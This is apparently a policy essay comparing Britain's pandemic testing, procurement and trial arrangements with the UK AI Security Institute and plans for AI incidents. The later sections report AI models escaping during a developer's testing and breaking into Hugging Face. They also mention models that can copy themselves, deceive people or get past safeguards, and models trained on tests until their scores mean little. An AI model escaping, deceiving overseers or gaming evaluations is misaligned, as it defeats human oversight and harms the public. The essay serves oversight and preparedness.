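In March 2020 Britain could carry out 2,000 to 3,000 Covid tests a day, but ministers wanted 100,000. Public Health England, the agency then responsible, had good virologists but no major purchasing operation and few contacts among test manufacturers. The health department took over and brought in external advisers to support a growing purchasing team. The programme became NHS Test and Trace in May.

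During the pandemic, outside advisers supplied skills that the government lacked or was short of, including project management, data analysis, checks on suppliers and logistics. They could also relieve exhausted officials. Deighton thought they were especially good at getting things done. But Hallett found that too few experienced officials were available to supervise them or show them how government worked, and that it was often unclear who had authority over what. Advisers also came and went quickly, which made it harder to build lasting knowledge.

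The biggest problems at Test and Trace concerned authority, and more advisers could not have solved them. Until September 2020 the programme had no power to approve its own spending, and health department officials signed contracts that they had not negotiated. That summer the department raised the testing target from 500,000 to 800,000 tests a day while staff were still seeking approval for the lower figure. They had to rewrite their case for new laboratories, and in July they asked the Cabinet Office to approve about £1.12 billion quickly. Theodore Agnew, the minister who had to consider the request, complained that he had less than a day to do so.

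The programme also benefited from experienced negotiators. When the Prime Minister's office told purchasing officials to "buy buy buy" rapid home tests and close the deals within a day, they kept negotiating over a weekend and saved hundreds of millions of pounds. An adviser hired to carry out the instruction would have found it harder to disobey.

Little of what the advisers learned seems to have stayed in government. In 2022 the government published a guide to using consultants, but Hallett says it contains no plan for hiring or supervising them in an emergency. The successor agency, the UK Health Security Agency, now works with companies to evaluate new tests before they are needed, though. The inquiry is examining Test and Trace separately and planned to publish that report in the autumn of 2026, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers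 without adequate PPE* (2026).

### The case for buying fast

Officials in March 2020 had good reasons to hurry. On 19 March the Cabinet Office calculated that England would run out of aprons and some masks in less than two weeks. Some hospital staff were making protective clothing out of bin bags. Chinese export prices for PPE rose by between 32% and 1,252%, depending on the type, and the price of a ventilator could double within a day. A buyer who held an ordinary competition would have lost the goods to another country, and people could have died because of the delay.

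Hallett credits officials with getting equipment at the speed and scale the crisis demanded, and mainly blames the lack of preparation. Urgency justifies high prices, direct awards and many purchases that later proved unnecessary.

Urgency does not justify sorting offers by who sent them. Experienced officials chasing VIP cases could not work on other offers, and an internal update in April warned that this was "obstructing progress of more viable opportunities". Northern Ireland sorted all offers the same way and reported no trouble with the volume, though it was buying for a much smaller population. Scotland and Wales also managed without a VIP lane. Urgency became a weaker excuse with time, too. In January 2021 a Treasury minister was still complaining that the health department asked for money at the last minute, or after it had already spent it.

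### Training officials and choosing advisers in advance

Hallett recommends that each of the four governments train a pool of officials in emergency purchasing. At least 20% of the staff in each nation's central health purchasing body would have to take the course, with a refresher every year. They would learn to apply the basic rules in volatile markets, and to use new, simplified emergency regulations and the plain buyer's guide that she wants published with them. The regulations would set minimum specifications and name the regulator for each type of equipment. She also wants officials to learn to manage outside advisers and to recognise conflicts of interest under pressure.

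She proposes a UK-wide agreement, renewed every three years, with specialist advisers pre-approved by the governments. The advisers would have to show that they understand both emergency purchasing and the civil service. The governments could also ask them to review emergency plans between crises, so that officials and advisers would already have worked together when the next one came.

These proposals are sensible, but Britain also had agreements in place in 2020. The emergency PPE contracts failed, and officials had largely exhausted the standing agreements for ventilators by 12 March, eight days after first using them. Advisers could run short in the same way if every government and large company called the same few firms in the same week. An approved list would be more useful if it reserved named people for a minimum number of days. Hallett also wants pandemic exercises to include purchasing.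 In one exercise, organisers could give the trainees and advisers several hundred offers, some with forged certificates, and count how many fakes they caught.

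## South Korean virus tests and the British RECOVERY trial: preparation made before the crisis

Hallett wants governments to train buyers and approve advisers before the next emergency. Two programmes in 2020 benefited from similar preparation. Private hospitals in South Korea were testing for Covid-19 within three weeks of the country's first case. In Britain, just under three months after enrolling its first patient, Oxford University's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on hospital patients, found that a cheap steroid saves lives.

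### South Korea after MERS

In 2015 South Korea had too few laboratories to cope with an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. The national disease control agency, now called the KDCA, did all the testing itself until the end of May, by which time the virus was spreading inside hospitals. It then brought in 17 regional public laboratories, five commercial ones and 40 hospitals in about a week. Testing kept rising in early June even as the number of patients fell, because laboratories had fallen behind. No company had an approved MERS test, so hospitals had to use kits sold only for research, and officials lost time working out which were accurate.

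Afterwards the government wrote a rule that lets the food and drug ministry temporarily approve unlicensed test kits during an outbreak. It also set up a standing group of officials and private laboratory experts. The ministry first used the rule in 2016, for MERS and Zika kits, according to Choi's *New Coronavirus Testing at Private Hospitals from the 7th*. For Zika, officials needed about 60 days to approve kits, recruit private laboratories and start testing. For the new coronavirus in 2020, the same steps took 10 days. The Zika and coronavirus tests both used PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so officials could reuse most of the procedures.

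The KDCA had also prepared for diseases that nobody had identified yet. *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, describes a laboratory task force that began work in 2018. On 17 December 2019 its staff worked through an imaginary outbreak, focusing on new coronaviruses, and concluded that they needed a test that could detect any coronavirus. They had one ready in early January. On 19 January it gave a positive result for a traveller from Wuhan, and the KDCA confirmed the country's first case the next day by sequencing fragments of the virus. By 24 January all 18 regional laboratories were running the general test, after each had passed a check on samples whose results the KDCA already knew.

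In late January 2020, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies from their Lunar New Year holiday to a meeting at Seoul's train station. The officials asked the companies for a test immediately and promised swift approval, according to The Star's *How Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020). On 28 January the KDCA invited applications, and the next day it published its own test method for companies to copy. The ministry approved the first kit, from Kogene Biotech, on 4 February, and 47 medical institutions started testing on 7 February.

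The KDCA and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine compared each kit with the KDCA's test instead of relying on the companies' own data, and the ministry approved only those that performed at least as well. Hospitals had to complete training and pass a proficiency test. Kim and colleagues report that by 9 March, 118 institutions could together do about 20,000 tests a day, equivalent to more than 120,000 in a country with the population of the United States.

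### The United States on the same dates

| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed case | First confirmed case |
| 4 February | Approval of the first company's kit | Approval of the government's own kit |
| 7–10 February | Testing begins at 47 medical institutions | Public laboratories report faulty kits |
| 20–21 February | Testing of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu begins | Seven public laboratories are using the kit |
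| 29 February | Testing continues with approved kits | Other laboratories may use their own tests |

The American kit came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, which normally makes the first test for a new disease. According to *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General, the CDC gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no procedures for making kits. On 15 January, the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and eventually got about 13, some of them part-time.

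The laboratory also needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers could not start for at least two weeks, so the CDC facility that was making the test's ingredients made the viral material too. It would normally have kept the two apart because of the risk of contamination. Staff then used about four versions of the quality checks and shipped kits before finishing the checks.

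Ten public laboratories reported on 10 February that part of the test was not working, and two days later the number had risen to 26. An official from the FDA, which authorises tests, visited the CDC and blamed contamination during manufacture. The CDC's investigators later agreed, but thought the test's design might also be flawed.

According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the kit, but when it asked the CDC on 21 February, it learned that seven were. The FDA dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that run the tests, and it had first learned of the problem from the press.

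### Knowledge and legal authority

American scientists knew how to make a test. The FDA's visitor judged the CDC's design sound, and several private developers were working on tests of their own. The FDA also had the legal power it needed under an emergency authority Congress had created in 2004, which it used to authorise the CDC's kit one day after receiving the complete application.

Many other laboratories did not know that they could apply too. Those that tried struggled to get patient samples or other viral material to prove their tests worked, and for most developers the shortage lasted until the middle or end of March. On 24 February the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests immediately. Five days later the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start as soon as they had checked their test and notified the agency, provided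 they applied in full within 15 working days. Seven laboratories did so in the first week and 65 by late March.

The rules therefore held back possible replacements for nearly three weeks after the first reports of faulty kits, although the FDA could relax the rules by announcement. The difference in planning was more important. Korean officials had learned in 2015 that public laboratories would not be enough, so they went to private companies when the country had only four cases. American officials had no national plan in case the CDC's kit failed.

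The late change also made tests less accurate. When the FDA examined 125 applications for tests that laboratories had developed, it found design or validation problems in 82. It was even more lenient with antibody tests, which show past infection. From 16 March companies could sell them without authorisation, and by November the FDA had removed 167 from its list of permitted products. In the spring it began having a federal cancer laboratory check antibody tests, and an FDA official believed that the US government had never before based authorisation decisions on its own testing. South Korea did not have to choose between speed and checking in February, because its government laboratories could check tests themselves.

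### RECOVERY's first nine days

Peter Horby, an Oxford professor of infectious diseases, chaired the group that advised the British government on new respiratory viruses. In February 2020 the group recommended that doctors test unproven Covid treatments in centrally co-ordinated clinical trials. Horby had applied for public money for a trial in China, according to the *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024). By the time the funder agreed, on 5 March, the epidemic was easing in China and growing in Britain, so the trial moved. His colleague Martin Landray had drafted a new protocol by the next day. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, endorsed the plan on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March.

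They could move this quickly partly because the protocol required so little work from hospitals. The trial assigned patients at random to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug, and the main outcome was whether they were alive 28 days later. Staff filled in a short follow-up form, and national health records increasingly supplied the rest. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the approach to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s that fitted into the routine of busy hospitals by keeping extra work to a minimum.

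Most of the organisation RECOVERY needed already existed. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) had a network of research nurses in hospitals and gave the trial its highest priority. It also paused the start of new studies unrelated to Covid, according to *Chapter 9* of a British technical report on the pandemic. One set of ethical and regulatory approvals covered the whole country, and 177 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, eventually took part. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the NIHR had also commissioned eight "hibernated" studies, designed in advance and left ready for an emergency. According to a Covid inquiry finding quoted on the trial's website, one of them informed RECOVERY.

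### Eleven thousand patients and a result

The trial needed many patients to give a clear answer. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, report that about 25% of patients were dying within 28 days. To detect a drug that cut this by a fifth, to 20%, the investigators calculated that they needed about 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care. With only 100 and 200 patients, death rates in two groups given the same treatment would typically differ by about five percentage points by chance, as much as the effect the investigators hoped to detect. With 2,000 and 4,000, they would typically differ by about 1.2 points.

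By 8 June RECOVERY had enrolled 11,303 patients, including 6,425 in the comparison of the steroid dexamethasone with usual care, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*. The team announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined. Dexamethasone cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among others who needed oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Hospitals began using the drug within hours of the announcement.

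Hallett cites an NHS England estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and 1 million worldwide by March 2021. The estimate depends on assumptions about how many patients received the drug and how many would have received a steroid anyway, so the worldwide figure in particular is rough. But even a much smaller number would be a remarkable result for a trial that began with a grant of £2.1 million.

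Horby had a potential conflict of interest because he had helped advise the government to set up a national trial and then ran it. Two arrangements limited the risk. An independent committee saw the results as they accumulated, usually every two weeks in the first months, while Horby and Landray did not. When the medicines regulator asked this committee to suspend recruitment or hand over interim figures on deaths, the committee settled the requests without revealing the figures, often outside working hours. From the summer of 2020, a separate panel also recommended which drugs to test. Horby thought this was much better than leaving the choice to his own advisory group, and it spared him much of the lobbying. In under a year the panel reviewed 336 nominations and recommended 30.

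### Other explanations for the speed

South Korea and, as far as anyone knew, the United States both had only a handful of cases in early February, so a small epidemic cannot explain why South Korea had many laboratories testing by the middle of the month and the United States did not. South Korea was fortunate to have about two weeks of practice before the outbreak in Daegu. Had that outbreak begun in January, South Korean hospitals would have faced the same shortage of tests as in 2015.

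RECOVERY needed a large epidemic, and at the peak in April more than 400 patients a day volunteered in Britain. But treating many patients isn't enough to show whether a treatment works. American doctors gave convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who had recovered, to more than 100,000 patients outside randomised trials. RECOVERY assigned 11,558 patients at random to plasma or usual care and found that plasma did not help people in hospital.

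South Korea's manufacturers mattered a great deal. By mid-March they had made enough kits to test about 520,000 people, according to Korea Biomedical Review. A country that had to import kits would have waited much longer. The United States also had manufacturers, but they started several weeks late because nobody had brought them in earlier. Once the CDC's contractors were producing its test, they released over 10 million in the third week of March.

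RECOVERY's result owed more to luck. On 9 March Horby's group ranked steroids below three other treatments for the hospital trial, and Nicholas White, an expert witness, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the success of steroids was a surprise. RECOVERY has reported on 14 Covid treatments, and 10 of them did nothing useful. Preparation did ensure that Britain would quickly find out whether the steroid dexamethasone worked. It may also explain why steroids were on the list, since one of the group's members was already adapting a planned trial of steroids for pandemic flu in January.

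The United States was unlucky that its test kits were contaminated. Otherwise, more than 100 laboratories might have been testing by the middle of February, and the American approach would have looked adequate. But a country that depends on one small laboratory should expect occasional failures.

A later episode at RECOVERY is probably the best evidence that arrangements mattered more than talent. In October 2021 Horby and Landray asked the health department for molnupiravir, a new antiviral. The government had disbanded the panel that recommended drugs and had to reconvene it. In December the department refused to supply the drug, and it reversed its decision only after the two men complained to Whitty. The first patient joined this part of the trial on 24 January 2022, more than 100 days after the request and longer than the whole dexamethasone study had taken. Only 923 patients took part,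 too few to rule out a modest benefit. The scientists and hospitals were the same as in 2020, but they no longer had a quick way to get drugs.

The government later asked RECOVERY to return its unspent money, although Horby wanted to use it to keep the trial going and study flu. A private funder now pays for that work. Hallett warns against letting such capabilities decline, but a trial is easy to cut between pandemics.

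### An equivalent for AI

For AI, the equivalent would be rules, agreements and test methods that officials and companies already use when nothing is wrong.

The rules would settle in advance who can order an outside examination of a model, which testers may take part, and when the emergency powers expire. They would also need a standard form. The FDA revised one of its test application templates six times by the end of May 2020 and cut it from 30 pages to 9, while some applicants were still using an older version. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommends writing templates for unknown diseases before the next emergency. An AI template could list what a company must provide on the first day of an incident, such as the model's activity logs, the computers it could reach and the passwords it held. Companies and outside testers would have to practise with the form, because American laboratories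 found that a rule achieves little when few people know about it.

Agreements signed before a crisis could secure access to the evidence. RECOVERY could not test molnupiravir without a supply of the drug, and testers of a closed AI model similarly depend on its developer. The agreements could specify which logs the developer keeps, how quickly testers can see them, who pays, and whom to call at night. They should also cover companies that rent out computing power, since an escaped model may be running on their machines.

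The test methods are the hardest part. South Korea's general coronavirus test was useful because it did not depend on knowing the particular virus. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for the same staff to run a standard set of tests on every new frontier model, checking whether it can do dangerous things such as break into networks or copy itself to other computers. During an incident, they would already know what the model could do and how it compared with earlier ones. Much as the KDCA checked its laboratories, governments could check the testers by giving them logs with hidden signs of a break-in and counting how many they find.

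Preparing tests for AI is harder for two reasons. The KDCA could publish its method because a virus does not change in response. A developer can train a model on a published test until the score means little, so a government would have to keep some of its tests secret and replace them often. Viruses also have enough in common that a procedure written for Zika in 2016 still worked for Covid in 2020. A test written for one generation of AI models may be useless for the next, and a team that last used its methods two years ago might not find this out until an incident had begun.

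## The UK AI Security Institute: the taskforce model applied to AI

Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff and tests each new generation of frontier models, often before leading companies release them. It started in 2023 as a taskforce that shared several features with the Vaccine Taskforce, including an outside chair with a line to the Prime Minister. Its record shows how quickly a taskforce can give a government technical competence in AI, and where that approach falls short.

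### Four names in under two years

In April 2023 the government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that companies can adapt to many uses. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the money was meant to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. The focus soon shifted to AI's dangers. In May Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

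Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became chair in June. The unit took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In late October Sunak announced that it would continue longer term as the AI Safety Institute, which he launched in November at a summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

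The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government still seemed concerned about losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that year that the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's research team started with one person. The Taskforce chose to measure itself by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The total passed 50 years within 11 weeks, and Hogarth (2023) reported 150 years seven weeks later. He did not give a headcount until February 2024.

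| Date | Time since Hogarth became chair | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Start | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | 11 weeks | Not published | More than 50 |
| 30 October 2023 | 18 weeks | Not published | 150 |
| 5 February 2024 | Almost 8 months | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | 11 months | More than 30 | – |
| October 2026 | Over 3 years | More than 100 | – |

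Counting experience is reasonable, because a department could hire 20 graduates and still have nobody able to judge a company's claims. But total experience is a poor measure of how much work the team could do. Fifty years could mean five people with ten years each, or one eminent professor and a few students. Hogarth did not explain whether people who worked part-time for the taskforce counted in full.

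In a crisis, the date when the team could first do useful work matters more. The team presented its first research at the Bletchley summit, about four months after Hogarth started. By early February 2024, more than nine months after the government announced the money, it had begun testing companies' models before release.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

When Hogarth arrived, the department had one frontier AI researcher among about 1,500 civil servants. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar in April 2023, and he had paused his PhD to join. Rajkumar and Hogarth began hiring for the taskforce in July, and by September they had researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety groups. One competent insider was enough to start a chain of recommendations like the one that produced Bingham's team.

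Persuading leading researchers to join was still the taskforce's hardest job. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". It offered recruits the chance to join the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Researchers elsewhere helped by urging people they knew to apply.

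The taskforce offered researchers practical benefits as well as a sense of purpose. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director while keeping his professorship. The taskforce also promised its researchers the same resources they would have at a leading AI company, including access to the companies' own models. Few universities could match those resources, so the offer was more attractive to academics than to people already at OpenAI or DeepMind.

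The most senior people took longer to arrive. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might hire some good people but probably nobody like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving agreed to join about seven months later, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, became a research director at the same time. Jade Leung, who had joined from OpenAI in October 2023, became chief technology officer the following spring. The AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then.

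Hogarth also needed somebody who understood Whitehall, much as Bingham had needed Nick Elliott. Sunak gave him a senior official straight from the Prime Minister's own staff, which few taskforces get. The official, Ollie Ilott, had been running the Prime Minister's domestic private office and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

British law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit after open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, allows exceptions such as short temporary appointments and secondments. The taskforce brought in Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, on secondment to help design tests of AI's social effects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government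 despite its lower salaries. They cite the commission's January 2026 account of urgent and specialist recruitment for a government priority.

Hogarth did not state in his first three reports how many researchers were hired through exceptions to the ordinary rules. A government that wants to copy him would need that number. If most won open competitions, their hiring shows that a good offer can attract experts under the ordinary rules. If most came on temporary terms, the government hired quickly but had to persuade them to stay or replace them within a year or two.

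Some early recruits left quickly. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, returned to his research and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms from AI, moved to a looser arrangement about three months after the taskforce announced her appointment. The team's total experience rose by only 18 years between November 2023 and January 2024, after rising by about 100 in the previous seven weeks. In September 2026 Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she will keep advising the government, and Burnham had yet to choose a new adviser. An institution that depends so heavily on a few well-known people is vulnerable to their departure, even on good terms.

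### Ordinary rules for money and conflicts of interest

The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but ministers did not give it special spending powers. The department's permanent secretary answered for its budget, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. This was tidier than the emergency purchasing of 2020, partly because the taskforce mostly needed to pay for salaries, computing power and small research contracts, and did not have to commit hundreds of millions of pounds in a weekend.

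The institute's conflicts of interest were harder to manage because it tests models made by companies where some of its leaders used to work and to which its staff may want to return. The taskforce applied the department's normal conflict of interest policy and the rules on jobs that officials take after leaving government. A ban on hiring from the industry would have excluded many of the people who knew how to do the work.

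In two letters published by UK Parliament, MPs have questioned the accountability of the institute and of people connected to it. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the government, concerned that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role while chairing ARIA, the research funder. Clifford is a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister and was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. In the same month a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. The date the institute offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The delay does not prove that anyone was avoiding scrutiny, but a body that advises the Prime Minister on urgent risks should be able to arrange a meeting with MPs.

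### What the institute can do now

Besides its £66 million a year, the AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It can also award more than £15 million in research grants. By its own account, it is the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

The institute measures how far a model would help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and tries to get past the safeguards meant to prevent this. It also checks whether a model can copy itself to other computers, deceive people or help build more powerful AI, and studies how models affect users. An official dealing with an escaped model would want to know about nearly all of these abilities on the first day.

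By December 2025 the institute had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That month it published its first public analysis of the results over time. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from this work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

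The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. The leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a dangerous new hacking skill, officials can therefore expect to have perhaps half a year before people can download a model with similar abilities, which no company can then switch off. This estimate is rough, and it counts from the closed model's release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

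The institute also publishes Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models, and ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help.

This is much more than an expert panel could provide. The staff have used the same methods on successive models, so they know what normal results look like and can notice when a new model does something different. The institute can check a company's claim that its latest model is no more dangerous than the last one, as long as the company lets it.

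### Access by agreement

Companies voluntarily give the institute pre-deployment access, which means it can test their models before release. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models, but at the end of October the taskforce was still working with them to secure it. Nine companies then agreed at the Bletchley summit that governments could test their next models before and after release, and testing had begun by early February 2024. Even with willing companies, it took more than seven months to turn the promise into a working arrangement.

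Companies can also refuse to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make them. They argue that recent events threaten the institute's approach, which depends on seeing the strongest models before release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had already lost access to a model in June. In October the government announced that it was testing the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. If the US government now has a say in which models the institute can see, the institute needs its goodwill as well as that of the companies.

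In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The new inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan, the AI minister, argued that laws need expert institutions behind them. But unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, his institute's hundred experts have no legal right to examine models.

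Access to a finished model also reveals little about how the company trained it. If a model behaves well in every test, the testers would like to know whether the developer trained it on similar tests, or noticed bad behaviour during training and kept training the model until the behaviour stopped appearing. The institute says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development methods, but the companies choose what to show.

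Pre-release testing may also come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during OpenAI's own testing. An agreement to share models shortly before release would not necessarily have given British testers access by then. After the incident, the chair of the science committee asked ministers what companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

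There are good arguments for keeping access voluntary. The institute could start without waiting for a new law, and a company that shares willingly may answer questions that a statute would not cover. British law has limited force against an American company that has not yet offered its model in Britain. Companies that dislike a compulsory regime might give testers only the legal minimum, or release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

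These arguments are strongest in ordinary times. During an incident, the company's interests may differ sharply from the public's, because the logs could expose it to lawsuits or lower its share price. The institute would then be asking for the most sensitive records just when the company had the most reason to refuse. A legal power that applied only to serious incidents would leave the everyday arrangement mostly unchanged, although companies might still worry about how often ministers would use it.

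### The AI Taskforce of July 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and announced a new AI Taskforce the same month. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, because it showed what a unit with authority and a clear line to the Prime Minister could do. Patrick Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which has also taken over responsibility for the AI Security Institute.

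Vallance is an obvious choice because he conceived the Vaccine Taskforce and knows both science and government. The Cabinet Office credits him with leading the taskforce and delivering the vaccination programme, which leaves out Bingham's seven months as chair. He also chairs a scheme to promote growth between Oxford and Cambridge.

The two taskforces are less alike in their aims. The AI Taskforce has no goal as easy to measure as doses of vaccine. It is supposed to direct the government's whole AI strategy, increase growth and get public services to use AI. Security was not among the aims in the first lines of the announcement, though Narayan did mention it. Coleman and Lawrence think the taskforce should have one mission, which for them is preparing the technology for an international agreement on AI. The case for a single mission holds even if one would choose a different one, because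 a unit with this many goals can report progress on the easy ones and postpone the rest, and its staff cannot tell which task to drop when an incident begins.

The reporting lines are also more complicated than Bingham's. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, but the taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and Narayan, and it is based with the First Secretary of State, Louise Haigh. This may work well for a long programme of reform, but in a three-day incident officials would need to know which of these people, if any, had the legal power to make a company shut down a model.

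Moving the institute to the centre of government is probably the part of the change that will help most in an emergency. Its staff are now closer to the people who would run the response, and Narayan can take their concerns straight to Cabinet. But an office whose main job is to spread AI through public services may find the institute's bad news inconvenient.

### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

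In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. The government planned to extend the pilots and to look at how operators and companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

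The National Cyber Security Centre and the institute also began working out how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents. The government conceded that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies it is designed to handle, and that dealing with one would require "new expertise and capabilities". The institute is the largest team of its kind, and its researchers are good at finding out what a model can do, but an incident would also require people who can trace an agent across other companies' networks, keep hospitals running and decide what to switch off.

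The pilots are a useful model for acquiring some of that expertise, because the staff who run them are learning to use AI in defence on real systems before an emergency. Near-miss reports would also help by giving officials small cases to practise on. But in October most of this was still a plan. Ministers were exploring amendments and had yet to settle the details with Parliament and the operators.

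### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Burnham asked them to publish the four-page letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

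Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and called the situation a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The agreement would have four parts:

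- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors

The government has put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries as well as the companies.

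On the Saturday before the committee hearing, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the same risks. Without the institute, he would have had to rely mainly on what company heads chose to tell him. Instead he had a written judgement from his own staff, in which they stated their uncertainty, in time to use it in Parliament. Officials lacked this kind of technical competence in the spring of 2020, when they could not tell that their vaccine consultants knew little about vaccines.

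The letter also shows the weakness in the institute's position. If companies use AI to build better AI, the most important events happen inside the companies before anybody prepares a model for release, and the institute sees this stage least. Burnham responded by asking companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation of their models, but he did not announce a power to inspect them. The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long.

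### How well the model transferred

There is a strong case that the taskforce model transferred to AI. In June 2023 the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher. Within eight months it had 23, some of them leaders in their field, and was testing unreleased models from companies that paid far better than it did. Several parts of the vaccine model seem to have helped: the outside chair, the capable official beside him, the Prime Minister's backing and a narrow job. The Bletchley summit also gave the team a deadline. Other governments had access to the same scientists, but most did not build anything comparable that year.

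The less favourable reading is that Britain had time. No emergency forced the taskforce to act in its first eight months, so it could wait for Irving, negotiate over access and run its first experiments as demonstrations. If the Hugging Face break-in had happened in July 2023, the government could have called on Rajkumar and Hogarth, but the companies had not yet provided the access they had promised. By the end of October it would have had a good research team but still no settled way to examine the models.

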